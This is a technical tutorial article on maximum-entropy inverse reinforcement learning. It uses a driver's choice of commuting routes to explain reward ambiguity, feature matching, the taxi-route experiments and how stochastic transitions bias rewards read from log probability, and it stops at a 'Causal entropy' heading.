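# Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Reading Reward from the Log Density of Expert Trajectories

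## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical score for each action in each situation, from its behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists later applications, including helicopter manoeuvres learned from an expert pilot, route prediction for taxis, and robots that steer around pedestrians.

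Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MaxEnt IRL) is a family of methods that assume the expert follows a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. ("Expert" is the field's word for whoever or whatever produced the behaviour, skilled or not.) Taking logarithms shows that the total reward equals the log probability plus an unknown constant. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method to deal with an ambiguity that Ng and Russell had already run into.

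### A driver as a Markov decision process

The usual model of behaviour in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a driver on the way to work, the *state* s is the stretch of road the car is on, and the *action* a is the choice at the next junction. *Transition probabilities* P(s'|s,a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. They depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. On a road map they are all 0 or 1, since a left turn at a given junction always leads to the same street. The *reward* r(s,a) is a number for taking action a in state s, here negative because driving takes time and effort. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its original value. A trip with a definite end can be modelled without discounting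 (γ = 1).

Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions at intersections as actions. They fitted the model to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers.

A *policy* π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* τ is one run of behaviour, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its probability is a product of the chance of the starting state and, for each step, the policy's probability for the action times the environment's probability for what follows:

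p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

The total reward of the trajectory is R(τ) = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …, and an optimal policy maximizes the average of R(τ).

Suppose the driver has three ways to work:

| Route | Minutes | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| River road | 20 | 6 |
| High street | 25 | 4 |
| Hill road | 30 | 2 |

If each minute has a reward of −1 and each turn a reward of −2, the totals are −32, −33 and −34, and the river road has the highest. Finding the best route from known rewards is the forward problem. In the inverse problem, an observer knows the map, sees the driver take the river road every morning, and has to infer the rewards for a minute and a turn.

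### Why not just copy the driver?

An observer who only wants a machine to drive the same way could skip the reward and train it to repeat the driver's choices, a method called behaviour cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard objection with a robot that must cross a city quickly. If the robot copies an expert, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection but not what to do at intersections the expert never visited. If it learns what made the expert's routes good, such as higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, it can plan new routes with those features.

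The same reasoning applies when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi point out that even a small change in transition noise can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays the same and a planner can optimise it again. Ng and Russell gave this as their reason for studying rewards. They call the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander, *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018).

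Another, more practical motive is that writing a reward by hand is hard, even for people who perform the task well. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for "driving well", which would have to weigh following distance against speed, lane choice, pedestrians and so on. They report that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

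However, the argument from transfer depends on finding the right reward, or at least one that agrees with it in the new environment, and finding such a reward is difficult.

### The zero reward

If every reward is zero, every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour, and the observer learns nothing from it.

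Ng and Russell found the exact set of rewards to which it belongs. Let R be the list of rewards for each state, and relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under that action and P_a for the table under some other action a. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward from each state onward if the expert carries on as before. The whole condition requires that no single departure from the expert's action leads, on average, to a better state. Zero satisfies it trivially. So does any constant reward, since all states then have the same value and departures make no difference. If two rewards satisfy the condition, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either.

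An obvious fix is to require that the expert's policy be the *only* optimal one. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere but, as Skanda Vaidyanath notes in a review of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero, because any acceptable reward remains acceptable when divided by a million. Ng and Russell therefore used a heuristic to choose among rewards. They maximized the total margin by which the expert's action beats the next best, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, weighted by λ. A linear program solves this efficiently, but above a certain λ the solution is zero again. There is also no reason to assume that a real driver's second-best route is much worse than the best.

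### Two different ambiguities

It helps to separate two things that an observer of behaviour does not know.

A finite set of demonstrations does not determine the policy, because many policies could have produced it. Suppose the driver took the river road on seven mornings out of ten and the high street on three. A driver who picks the river road with probability 0.7 produces that split 27 percent of the time, but a driver who tosses a coin between the two also produces it 12 percent of the time. Observing more mornings would narrow this down, but it would not show what the driver would do on roads the driver never reaches.

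The other unknown is the reward behind the policy, and more data of the same kind does not help identify it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined. The rewards that fit a given policy are called the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that this set contains many rewards whether the expert is modelled as strictly optimal or as acting with the randomness of MaxEnt IRL.

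The three routes show how many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. If a minute costs 1, a driver who always takes the river road could assign a turn any cost from 0 to 2.5, because the river road is best below 2.5 and all three routes tie at 2.5. Observing more mornings won't distinguish a driver who ignores turns from one who counts each as two lost minutes. Suppose the city then opens a bypass that takes 24 minutes with 2 turns. The driver who ignores turns stays on the river road, which costs 20 compared with 24 for the bypass. The other driver switches, because the river road costs 32 and the bypass 28. The two rewards fit the old behaviour equally well but give different predictions for the new map, and IRL is meant to handle such changes.

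Some differences between rewards do not cause this kind of damage. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that some, such as a change of scale or an adjustment called potential shaping, never alter the optimal policy. Others alter it only in states that do not appear in the demonstrations, so an observer cannot notice these differences in advance.

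### Matching the expert's average features

Abbeel and Ng found a way to imitate an expert without settling which reward is the true one. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, measurable properties of a state or action such as minutes spent or turns made:

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a) + … = w · φ(s,a)

The features φ are known and the weights w are not. Because the sum is linear, the average total reward of a policy depends on the policy only through its *feature expectations* μ(π), the average discounted total of each feature along its trajectories:

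average R(τ) under π = w · μ(π)

If a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, the two policies earn the same expected reward under any weights, including the true ones. For example, two drivers who both average 25 minutes and 4 turns have the same average reward, whatever the penalty for each minute and each turn. If the two vectors of feature expectations are instead within a distance ε of each other, and the weight vector w has length at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

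The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is below ε. It then mixes the collected policies by choosing one at random at the start of each run, with set probabilities, and following it throughout. Some mixture will have feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

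Abbeel and Ng proved that this algorithm stops after a bounded number of rounds, and that 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are enough for k features, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ. The bound is loose. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, a 5 percent chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, it comes to about 12,000 trajectories. In their grid-world test, with 64 features, the algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, and needed far fewer than methods that copied actions directly.

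Abbeel and Ng also tested their algorithm on a simulated highway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including "nice" and "nasty", which meant hitting as many cars as possible. They judged that the learned drivers reproduced every style. For the nice style, the algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 and the right lane +0.032. For the nasty style, it gave collisions +0.234. These weights are sensible, but Abbeel and Ng say that their theory only guarantees performance, not the weights. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the driver cares about the view and no feature records it, an imitator that matches the listed features can still do worse by the driver's standards, by an amount that grows with the missing part of the reward.

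Feature matching avoids the ambiguity about rewards without resolving it, and it leaves a similar ambiguity about policies. Ziebart and colleagues raised both objections: any policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies have the same feature counts. For example, a driver who averages 25 minutes and 4 turns could always take the high street, split mornings evenly between the river road and the hill road, or take each of the three routes a third of the time. An observer who knows only the averages cannot tell these policies apart, although they give the routes very different probabilities.

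The weights are not determined either. For any of these three policies to be optimal, the three routes must tie, which happens when the weight on a turn is exactly 2.5 times the weight on a minute. Weights of −2 per minute and −5 per turn satisfy this, as do −20 and −50, zero and zero, and even +2 and +5, which would describe a driver who enjoys delay. Because the routes tie, each of these rewards also has several optimal policies. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) mentions this difficulty alongside the usual one, that many rewards can make the same policy optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still sets up IRL as feature matching and gives the all-zero reward as its example of why the problem is ill-posed.

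### Entropy and Kullback-Leibler divergence

To choose among policies that match the same averages, an observer needs some further criterion. MaxEnt IRL uses *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over outcomes x it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

with natural logarithms. This is the average of −log p(x), a quantity that is large for improbable outcomes, so entropy is high when outcomes are hard to predict. The driver who always takes the high street has entropy 0. An even split between two routes has entropy log 2 ≈ 0.69, and an even split among three has log 3 ≈ 1.10. The principle of maximum entropy, in Gleave and Toyer's statement of it, is to pick the distribution with the highest entropy among those consistent with the data. Here it selects the three-way split, which favours no route beyond what the averages require.

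A related quantity, the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, measures how far one distribution p is from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

Suppose an expert takes the river road three times in four and the high street otherwise, while ordinary drivers split evenly between the two. Then D = 0.75 · log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log(0.25/0.5) ≈ 0.13. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and infinite when an outcome has positive probability under p but zero probability under q. It is not symmetric, since swapping the expert and the ordinary drivers gives 0.14.

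When q is an even spread over n options, the divergence equals log n − H(p). In the example that is 0.69 − 0.56, again 0.13. Maximising entropy therefore keeps p as close as possible to an even spread. With another baseline, the divergence is still the average of log [p(x)/q(x)] over the expert's choices. This log ratio is positive for options the expert chooses more often than the baseline does, and negative for options the expert chooses less often.

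## How maximum entropy turns log probability into reward

If an observer knows only that a driver averages 25 minutes and 4 turns, the principle of maximum entropy assigns equal probability to the three routes. For any other averages, the same principle gives a formula that contains a reward function, although the problem was stated without one.

### Maximising entropy with the averages fixed

On a road map every action has one certain result, so the driver's choices settle the whole trajectory. Ziebart and colleagues therefore put probabilities directly on trajectories. (Where chance also affects what happens, the derivation needs a correction.)

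Let φ_k(τ) be the total of feature k along trajectory τ, for example its minutes, and let f_k be the expert's average for that total. The observer wants the distribution p with the highest entropy, subject to Σ p(τ) φ_k(τ) = f_k for each feature and Σ p(τ) = 1. The usual method for such problems is to form a *Lagrangian*, which adds every constraint to the objective with its own multiplier. Call the multipliers w_k for the features and η for the total probability:

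L = −Σ p(τ) log p(τ) + Σ_k w_k [Σ p(τ) φ_k(τ) − f_k] − η [Σ p(τ) − 1]

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(τ) is zero:

−log p(τ) − 1 + w · φ(τ) − η = 0

So log p(τ) equals w · φ(τ) minus a number, 1 + η, that is the same for every trajectory. That number has to make the probabilities add up to one, which fixes it as log Z:

p(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w · φ(τ)) over all trajectories

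Z is the *normaliser*, or partition function. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so no other distribution does as well.

Abbeel and Ng took the same weighted sum of features, w · φ(τ), as the total reward, so p(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z, with the multipliers as reward weights. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) traces the linear form of the reward to the feature-matching constraint. If a multiplier is zero, the observer would have predicted the same average without its constraint. Gleave and Toyer consider it "(somewhat) justified" to read the multipliers as reward weights, because the equations for the resulting policy resemble those for optimal planning.

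Under this model, routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by e ≈ 2.72. A driver with rewards of −32, −33 and −34 for the river road, the high street and the hill road would take them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time. The distribution in the formula is over trajectories, and the method returns a single reward function. Gammelli and colleagues introduce MaxEnt IRL as a search for a distribution over reward functions, which can mislead a newcomer.

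The normalizing sum Z can be infinite. A map with loops has infinitely many routes. If the number of routes roughly triples with each extra junction, and each junction lowers the total reward by less than log 3 ≈ 1.10, the longer routes add more and more to Z. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every reward is negative. It cannot happen with a finite horizon or with discounting.

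### Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood

The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of the weights. One way to find them is to choose the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The average log probability of the demonstrated trajectories is

ℓ(w) = w · f − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z with respect to w_k is Σ φ_k(τ) exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z, which is the average of feature k under the model. The gradient of the log likelihood is therefore

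∂ℓ/∂w_k = f_k − (the model's average of φ_k)

The gradient is zero exactly when the model's averages match the expert's. Maximum likelihood within the exponential family and maximum entropy under matched averages therefore give the same distribution. Since ℓ is concave, gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* still uses this likelihood and gradient in 2026.

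Suppose the driver takes the river road 60 percent of the time, the high street 30 percent and the hill road 10 percent, for an average of 22.5 minutes, and the observer uses minutes as the only feature:

| Weight per minute | Model's average minutes | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | −2.5 |
| −0.1 | 23.4 | −0.9 |
| −0.2 | 22.1 | +0.4 |
| −0.167 | 22.5 | 0 |

With a weight of zero, the model chooses the three routes equally often. Its average trip is then slower than the experts', so the gradient lowers the weight. At −0.2, the average trip is too fast. The fitted weight is −0.167, which gives the three routes probabilities of 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 percent.

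Because the averages match, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of equal expected reward still holds. Gleave and Toyer note that the likelihood view also works for nonlinear rewards, such as a neural network's output. The gradient is then the difference between the reward's average slope on the expert's trajectories and its average slope on the model's. The maximum-entropy justification no longer applies for these rewards, but they say the method still seems to work well in practice.

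A driver who always takes the river road averages exactly 20 minutes. No finite weight can reproduce that average, so fitting pushes the weight towards minus infinity. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) only requires each average to match within a tolerance ε_k, set from the number of demonstrations. This subtracts a penalty Σ ε_k|w_k| from the log likelihood. With a tolerance of half a minute, the weight is −0.475 and the model gives the river road a probability of 91 percent.

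On a real map, Z is hard to sum directly because the number of routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing the routes by working backwards from the destination, where they set Z to 1. At each earlier junction, they multiply the exponentiated reward of each available turn by the Z of the place it leads to, then add the products to get the junction's Z. A turn's probability is its share of that sum. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute how often the model visits each road on average, which gives the averages for the gradient. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* found that the published algorithms compute these averages only approximately, as Ziebart confirmed. It gives an exact version that also handles demonstrations of different lengths and recovered rewards better in its experiments.

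### Reasons for preferring the highest entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum-entropy principle in 1957. In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) starts from the requirement that two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. He recommends the maximum-entropy distribution because it is "maximally noncommittal" about everything except the given data. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, summarises Jaynes's view that equal probabilities are the least prejudiced choice in total ignorance, and that an inference should use all the available information and nothing more.

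Over 12 mornings, a driver can average 25 minutes by taking the high street every day, which can happen in only one order. Six mornings on the river road and six on the hill road give the same average and can be arranged in 924 orders. Four mornings on each of the three routes also give that average, and can be arranged in 34,650 orders. If every sequence with the right average is equally plausible, the observer should expect something close to an even split across the three routes.

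Grünwald and Dawid (2004) remark in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* that the rationales for maximum entropy "have often been unclear or disputed", and they develop a different one based on game theory. A forecaster announces a probability q(τ) for each route τ. An opponent then picks the driver's true distribution, which can be any distribution that matches the known averages. When the driver takes route τ, the forecaster's penalty is −log q(τ), known as *log loss*.

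If the forecaster announces the maximum-entropy distribution, the loss on route τ is log Z − w · φ(τ). The average loss depends only on the average features, which the opponent cannot change, so it is log Z − w · f whatever the opponent does. If the opponent picks the maximum-entropy distribution, any other forecast q has a higher average loss, and the excess is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The maximum-entropy forecast therefore has the smallest worst-case average loss.

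When the driver's trips average 25 minutes and 4 turns, an even split across the three routes always has a log loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10. A forecast that puts 80 percent on the high street and 10 percent on each of the others has a loss of 0.22 if the driver always takes the high street, but 2.30 if the driver never does. *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* uses this worst-case guarantee to justify a version of the method for decisions made as information arrives.

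Grünwald and Dawid neither advocate nor criticise maximum entropy. They warn that minimax reasoning has its own problems and that maximum entropy still conflicts with Bayesian updating.

A more important limit for IRL is that neither argument gives any reason to think drivers really choose routes this way. Both concern what an observer should predict from a few averages. To infer what a driver wants from the formula, the observer must also assume that the driver chooses routes with probability proportional to exponentiated reward.

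### Reading the reward off the probabilities

Under that assumption the formula also works in reverse. Let p_E(τ) be the probability that the expert follows trajectory τ. A *temperature* α sets how much reward one unit of log probability is worth, so that p_E(τ) = exp(R(τ)/α)/Z, where Z now sums exp(R(τ)/α). A low temperature describes an expert who almost always takes the best route, and a high one an expert who chooses nearly at random. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

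R(τ) = α log p_E(τ) + α log Z

For the driver who splits mornings 60, 30 and 10 percent, with α = 1:

| Route | Frequency | Log probability | Reward relative to the river road |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 60% | −0.511 | 0 |
| High street | 30% | −1.204 | −0.693 |
| Hill road | 10% | −2.303 | −1.792 |

The driver takes the river road twice as often as the high street, so the river road's reward is higher by log 2 ≈ 0.693. The driver takes the high street three times as often as the hill road, so the high street's reward is higher by log 3 ≈ 1.099. The normaliser cancels from both differences.

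The normalizing constant does not cancel from the level of the rewards, so the observed route frequencies cannot determine that level. Adding 100 to each of the rewards −0.511, −1.204 and −2.303 leaves the frequencies unchanged, so the observer cannot tell whether the driver enjoys the commute or dreads it. This does not affect comparisons of routes between the same two places, but it can cause problems in other uses. The temperature α is also unknown. If it is 10 instead of 1, the gaps between successive rewards are 6.93 and 10.99 instead of 0.693 and 1.099, and the driver cares ten times as much about the choice of route but is also ten times as erratic.

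### Why the reward needs restrictions

The identity holds for any distribution that gives every trajectory a positive probability, because setting R(τ) = log p_E(τ) makes the model fit perfectly. An observer who can assign a separate reward to each trajectory has therefore only rewritten the frequencies on a log scale, and no observed frequencies could be evidence against the model.

Restricting the reward makes the model testable. If the reward depends only on minutes, the gaps in log probability between successive routes must be equal, because the routes are 5 minutes apart. The driver's gaps are 0.693 and 1.099, which is why the fit above gave 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 percent instead of the true figures. Such a misfit would suggest that something besides minutes matters to the driver, but this one is small. Over 100 mornings, the total log likelihood would average only 0.33 higher under the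 true frequencies than under the minutes-only model.

Requiring the total reward to be a sum over steps also restricts the model. Suppose two roads lead to a bridge and two lead away from it. If each road has its own reward, the driver's choice after the bridge cannot depend on the road taken to reach it, so the model cannot describe a driver who always pairs the scenic approach with the scenic exit.

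In return, the observer can predict how often the driver will take new routes. The minutes-only reward predicts that the driver will use the new 24-minute bypass 24 percent of the time. A table of log probabilities for the old routes gives no prediction for the bypass, since the bypass was not among them.

However, the answer depends on the choice of features. On the old routes, every 5 extra minutes come with 2 fewer turns, so a reward based only on turns fits the demonstrations equally well, with a weight of +0.417 per turn. This reward predicts 10 percent for the bypass, which has 2 turns. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the fitted weights as unique, but that is true only if no feature is a linear function of the others across the available routes.

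### Predicting taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested a restricted reward of this kind on their taxi data, which covered over 100,000 miles of driving in 12 weeks. They cut the GPS traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, then trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

They described each route by 22 features: miles on each type of road, in each speed category and with each number of lanes, plus the number of turns of each kind. They assumed that the weights do not depend on the destination, so they could learn one set of weights from trips all over the city. To save computing time and limit loops, they compared each demonstrated route with a fixed set of reasonably good routes instead of all possible ones.

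They compared MaxEnt IRL with three alternatives. The first predicts the fastest route. *Maximum margin planning* searches for rewards that make the demonstrated routes better than all others by a margin, and gives no probabilities. The *action model* assigns probabilities at each junction separately, in proportion to the exponential of the best total reward still obtainable after each turn. They tested the action model with both its most probable route and the route with the highest total reward under its learned rewards.

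| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the true route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | n/a |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | n/a |
| Action model, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action model, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | n/a |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt IRL did best on every measure, and Ziebart and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant at the 1 percent level. On matched distance, it beat the fastest route by 6.4 percentage points, but the action model, which also learns costs, beat it by 5.4, so most of the gain comes from learning costs at all. The difference between the two models is more striking in log probability, where MaxEnt IRL typically gave the driver's actual route a probability of about 1 in 940 (the geometric mean),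 compared with 1 in 2,700 for the action model.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference between MaxEnt IRL and the action model with three equally good paths from A to B. One path separates at the first junction, while the other two share a road and split later. MaxEnt IRL gives each path a probability of one third. The action model splits probability evenly at each junction, so the separate path gets 50 percent and the other two get 25 percent each. Its proportions can differ for the return trip from B to A. Researchers call this effect *label bias*, and it can even make the highest-reward route less probable than a worse one.

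The study measures how well the model predicts routes, but it has no independent record of the drivers' preferences to check the learned weights against. The weights are at least plausible. They include a penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment, on a scale that fixes interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, and this discourages routes made of many short streets.

The same group extended the model in *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) to let costs depend on context such as time of day, accidents and congestion. According to *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues), the extended model's predicted routes matched 82.6 percent of the distance drivers travelled, and for 61.0 percent of trips they matched at least 90 percent of the distance. Markov models, which predict each turn from the destination and how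 often drivers previously made that turn, matched about 62 percent of the distance.

### Entropy relative to a baseline

Plain entropy treats an even spread over trajectories as the neutral starting point. Boularias and colleagues replaced it with a *baseline distribution* q(τ), the behaviour of some other policy. They minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(p‖q) under the same feature constraints. In the derivation, log p(τ) becomes log [p(τ)/q(τ)] and everything else stays as it was:

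p(τ) = q(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ q(τ) exp(R(τ))

If the expert behaves this way at temperature α, then

R(τ) = α log [p_E(τ)/q(τ)] + constant

If the baseline is an even spread, this is the earlier identity with a different constant. Other baselines can change how the routes rank by reward. If ordinary drivers take the river road 80 percent of the time and the other two routes 10 percent each, the driver who splits 60, 30 and 10 has log ratios of −0.288 for the river road, 1.099 for the high street and 0 for the hill road. The high street has the highest reward because this driver uses it three times as often as ordinary drivers do.

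Whether that is right depends on why ordinary drivers take the river road. If they take it because the signposts point that way, dividing by the baseline removes an influence unrelated to the expert's preferences. If they take it because it is fast, the division removes the value of speed from the recovered reward, leaving only how the expert's tastes differ from other people's.

*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that MaxEnt IRL and the method of Boularias and colleagues differ only in their baselines. In MaxEnt IRL, the baseline contains only the environment's transition probabilities, which on a road map gives every feasible route equal weight. Boularias and colleagues multiply these probabilities by the action probabilities of a baseline policy. If all trajectories have the same length, a uniformly random baseline policy gives the same result as MaxEnt IRL.

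A uniform policy does not give paths of different lengths the same probability. On the map with three paths from A to B, it takes the separate path half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. If a driver takes each path a third of the time, MaxEnt IRL assigns all three the same reward. If reward is instead the log of the driver's probability divided by the uniform policy's, the separate path's reward is log 2 lower than that of each of the other two.

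When trajectories vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, the "even spread" is ambiguous. Jaynes recognised that maximum entropy gives different answers for a continuous quantity when the parameter used to describe it changes. Suppose a driver's speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 100 kilometres per hour. The density of speed is flat, which suggests that the driver is indifferent. Measured in minutes per kilometre, the same behaviour has a density four times as high at the fast end as at the slow end, which suggests a preference for speed, with a reward difference of log 4 ≈ 1.39. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same point avoids the problem, because a change of parameter multiplies both densities by the same factor.

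Boularias and colleagues had a practical motive for their baseline as well. Computing Z normally requires the environment's transition probabilities, which are often unknown. They instead sample trajectories from any convenient policy π and weight each one by

[b(τ)/π(τ)] · exp(R(τ))

where b(τ) and π(τ) are the products of the two policies' action probabilities along the trajectory. The transition probabilities appear in both the baseline and the sampling distribution, so they cancel. The weighted average of the sampled features then stands in for the model's average in the gradient.

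They tested this on two simulated tasks in which actions sometimes fail, with 10 demonstrations each. On a racetrack with 5,100 states, their method and a version of MaxEnt IRL that learned the transition probabilities from samples both produced nearly optimal driving. In a 50-by-50 grid with random starting points, MaxEnt IRL missed the large reward at the goal and its policies earned an average reward of about zero, while the relative-entropy method found a reward similar to the expert's from only 10 sampled trajectories. They attribute the failure mainly to an inaccurate learned model of the transitions, so the result is stronger evidence for avoiding such a model than for using any particular baseline.

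## Separating choice from luck in random environments

On a road map, the probability of a route depends only on the driver's choices. In many other settings, random events also affect the trajectory, such as a robot's wheel slipping or a train closing a crossing. The trajectory's probability then depends partly on events the expert did not choose, so its logarithm no longer measures reward alone.

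### The log density includes luck

The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is a sum of terms for the starting state, the policy and the environment:

log p(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

Only the middle term reflects what the expert chose. Suppose a driver takes the same road every morning, and a train closes its level crossing one morning in ten. A trip with the crossing open is nine times as probable as a trip with it closed, so its log density is higher by log 9 ≈ 2.20. An observer who reads reward off the log density concludes that the driver prefers an open crossing by 2.20. If the railway then runs so many trains that the crossing is closed nine mornings in ten, the same observer concludes that the driver prefers a closed crossing by 2.20, even though the driver's choices and tastes have not changed.

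### Buying luck at a log cost

An apparent remedy is to keep the exponential of reward and multiply it by the transition probabilities:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · exp(R(τ)) / Z

Ziebart and colleagues proposed this formula in 2008 as an approximation for cases where randomness in the transitions has little effect on behaviour. It fails badly when the randomness matters. Suppose a safe action pays 1, while a risky one pays 2 or −100 with equal chance:

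| | Safe | Risky, win | Risky, lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | −100 |
| Weight in the naive formula | e¹ ≈ 2.72 | 0.5e² ≈ 3.69 | 0.5e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0 |
| Probability in the naive formula | 42% | 58% | ≈ 0 |
| Probability if the agent always gambles | 0 | 50% | 50% |

No agent can win 58 percent of the time, because even always gambling wins only half the time. Any real policy also loses exactly as often as it wins, whereas the naive formula assigns losing almost no probability. An agent that gambled 58 percent of the time would earn about −28 on average, compared with 1 for playing safe.

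Gleave and Toyer explain the error by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, which becomes R(τ) + Σ log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t). In effect, the agent can choose a lucky outcome by accepting a penalty equal to minus the log of its probability. Winning the gamble incurs a penalty of log 2 ≈ 0.69 but gains 1 over the safe action, so the formula makes winning more likely than the safe action. The penalty for a one-in-a-million outcome is only 13.8. If a lottery ticket gives a reward of 20 with that probability and nothing otherwise, and the safe action still gives 1, the naive formula assigns the winning trajectory a probability of 99 percent.

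Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with RiskyPath, an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure two-step route, or try a one-step shortcut that ends half the time in a state worth −100. The sure route always has the higher expected return, but with strong enough discounting the naive formula favours the shortcut because it reaches the goal sooner. If the agent collects each reward once, on arrival, this happens when γ is below 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31.

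The approximation came from a more careful formula. Ziebart and colleagues imagined fixing the outcome of every action in advance, which makes the environment deterministic. They applied the ordinary exponential formula to each of these deterministic worlds and averaged the results. In the gamble, this gives 37 percent for winning, 63 percent for playing safe and almost nothing for losing. These are the frequencies of an agent who sees how the gamble will turn out before deciding whether to take it. To make the calculation tractable, they then assumed that Z is the same in every world, but in the gamble it is 10.1 in the winning world and 2.7 in the losing one.

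The same formula appears in a different line of research, which treats planning as statistical inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attaches to each step a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(r), and asks which trajectories are probable given that every answer is yes. Knowing that a run went well is evidence that the agent acted well, but also that it was lucky. Levine shows that the resulting value of an action is

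r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

where V(s') is the value of the next state and E averages over the possible next states. One excellent outcome can dominate this average even if the others are terrible and likely. In the gamble, the risky action gets a value of 1.31 instead of −49. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature."

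*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defends the naive formula as the exact solution to a different problem. Of all distributions that match the expert's average features, the formula gives the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from a baseline set by the transition probabilities. The derivation is correct, but no policy can produce some of these distributions, such as one in which a fair gamble is won more often than lost. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) identifies the missing requirement that the solution must be the product of the real transition probabilities and a policy.

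### Causal entropy

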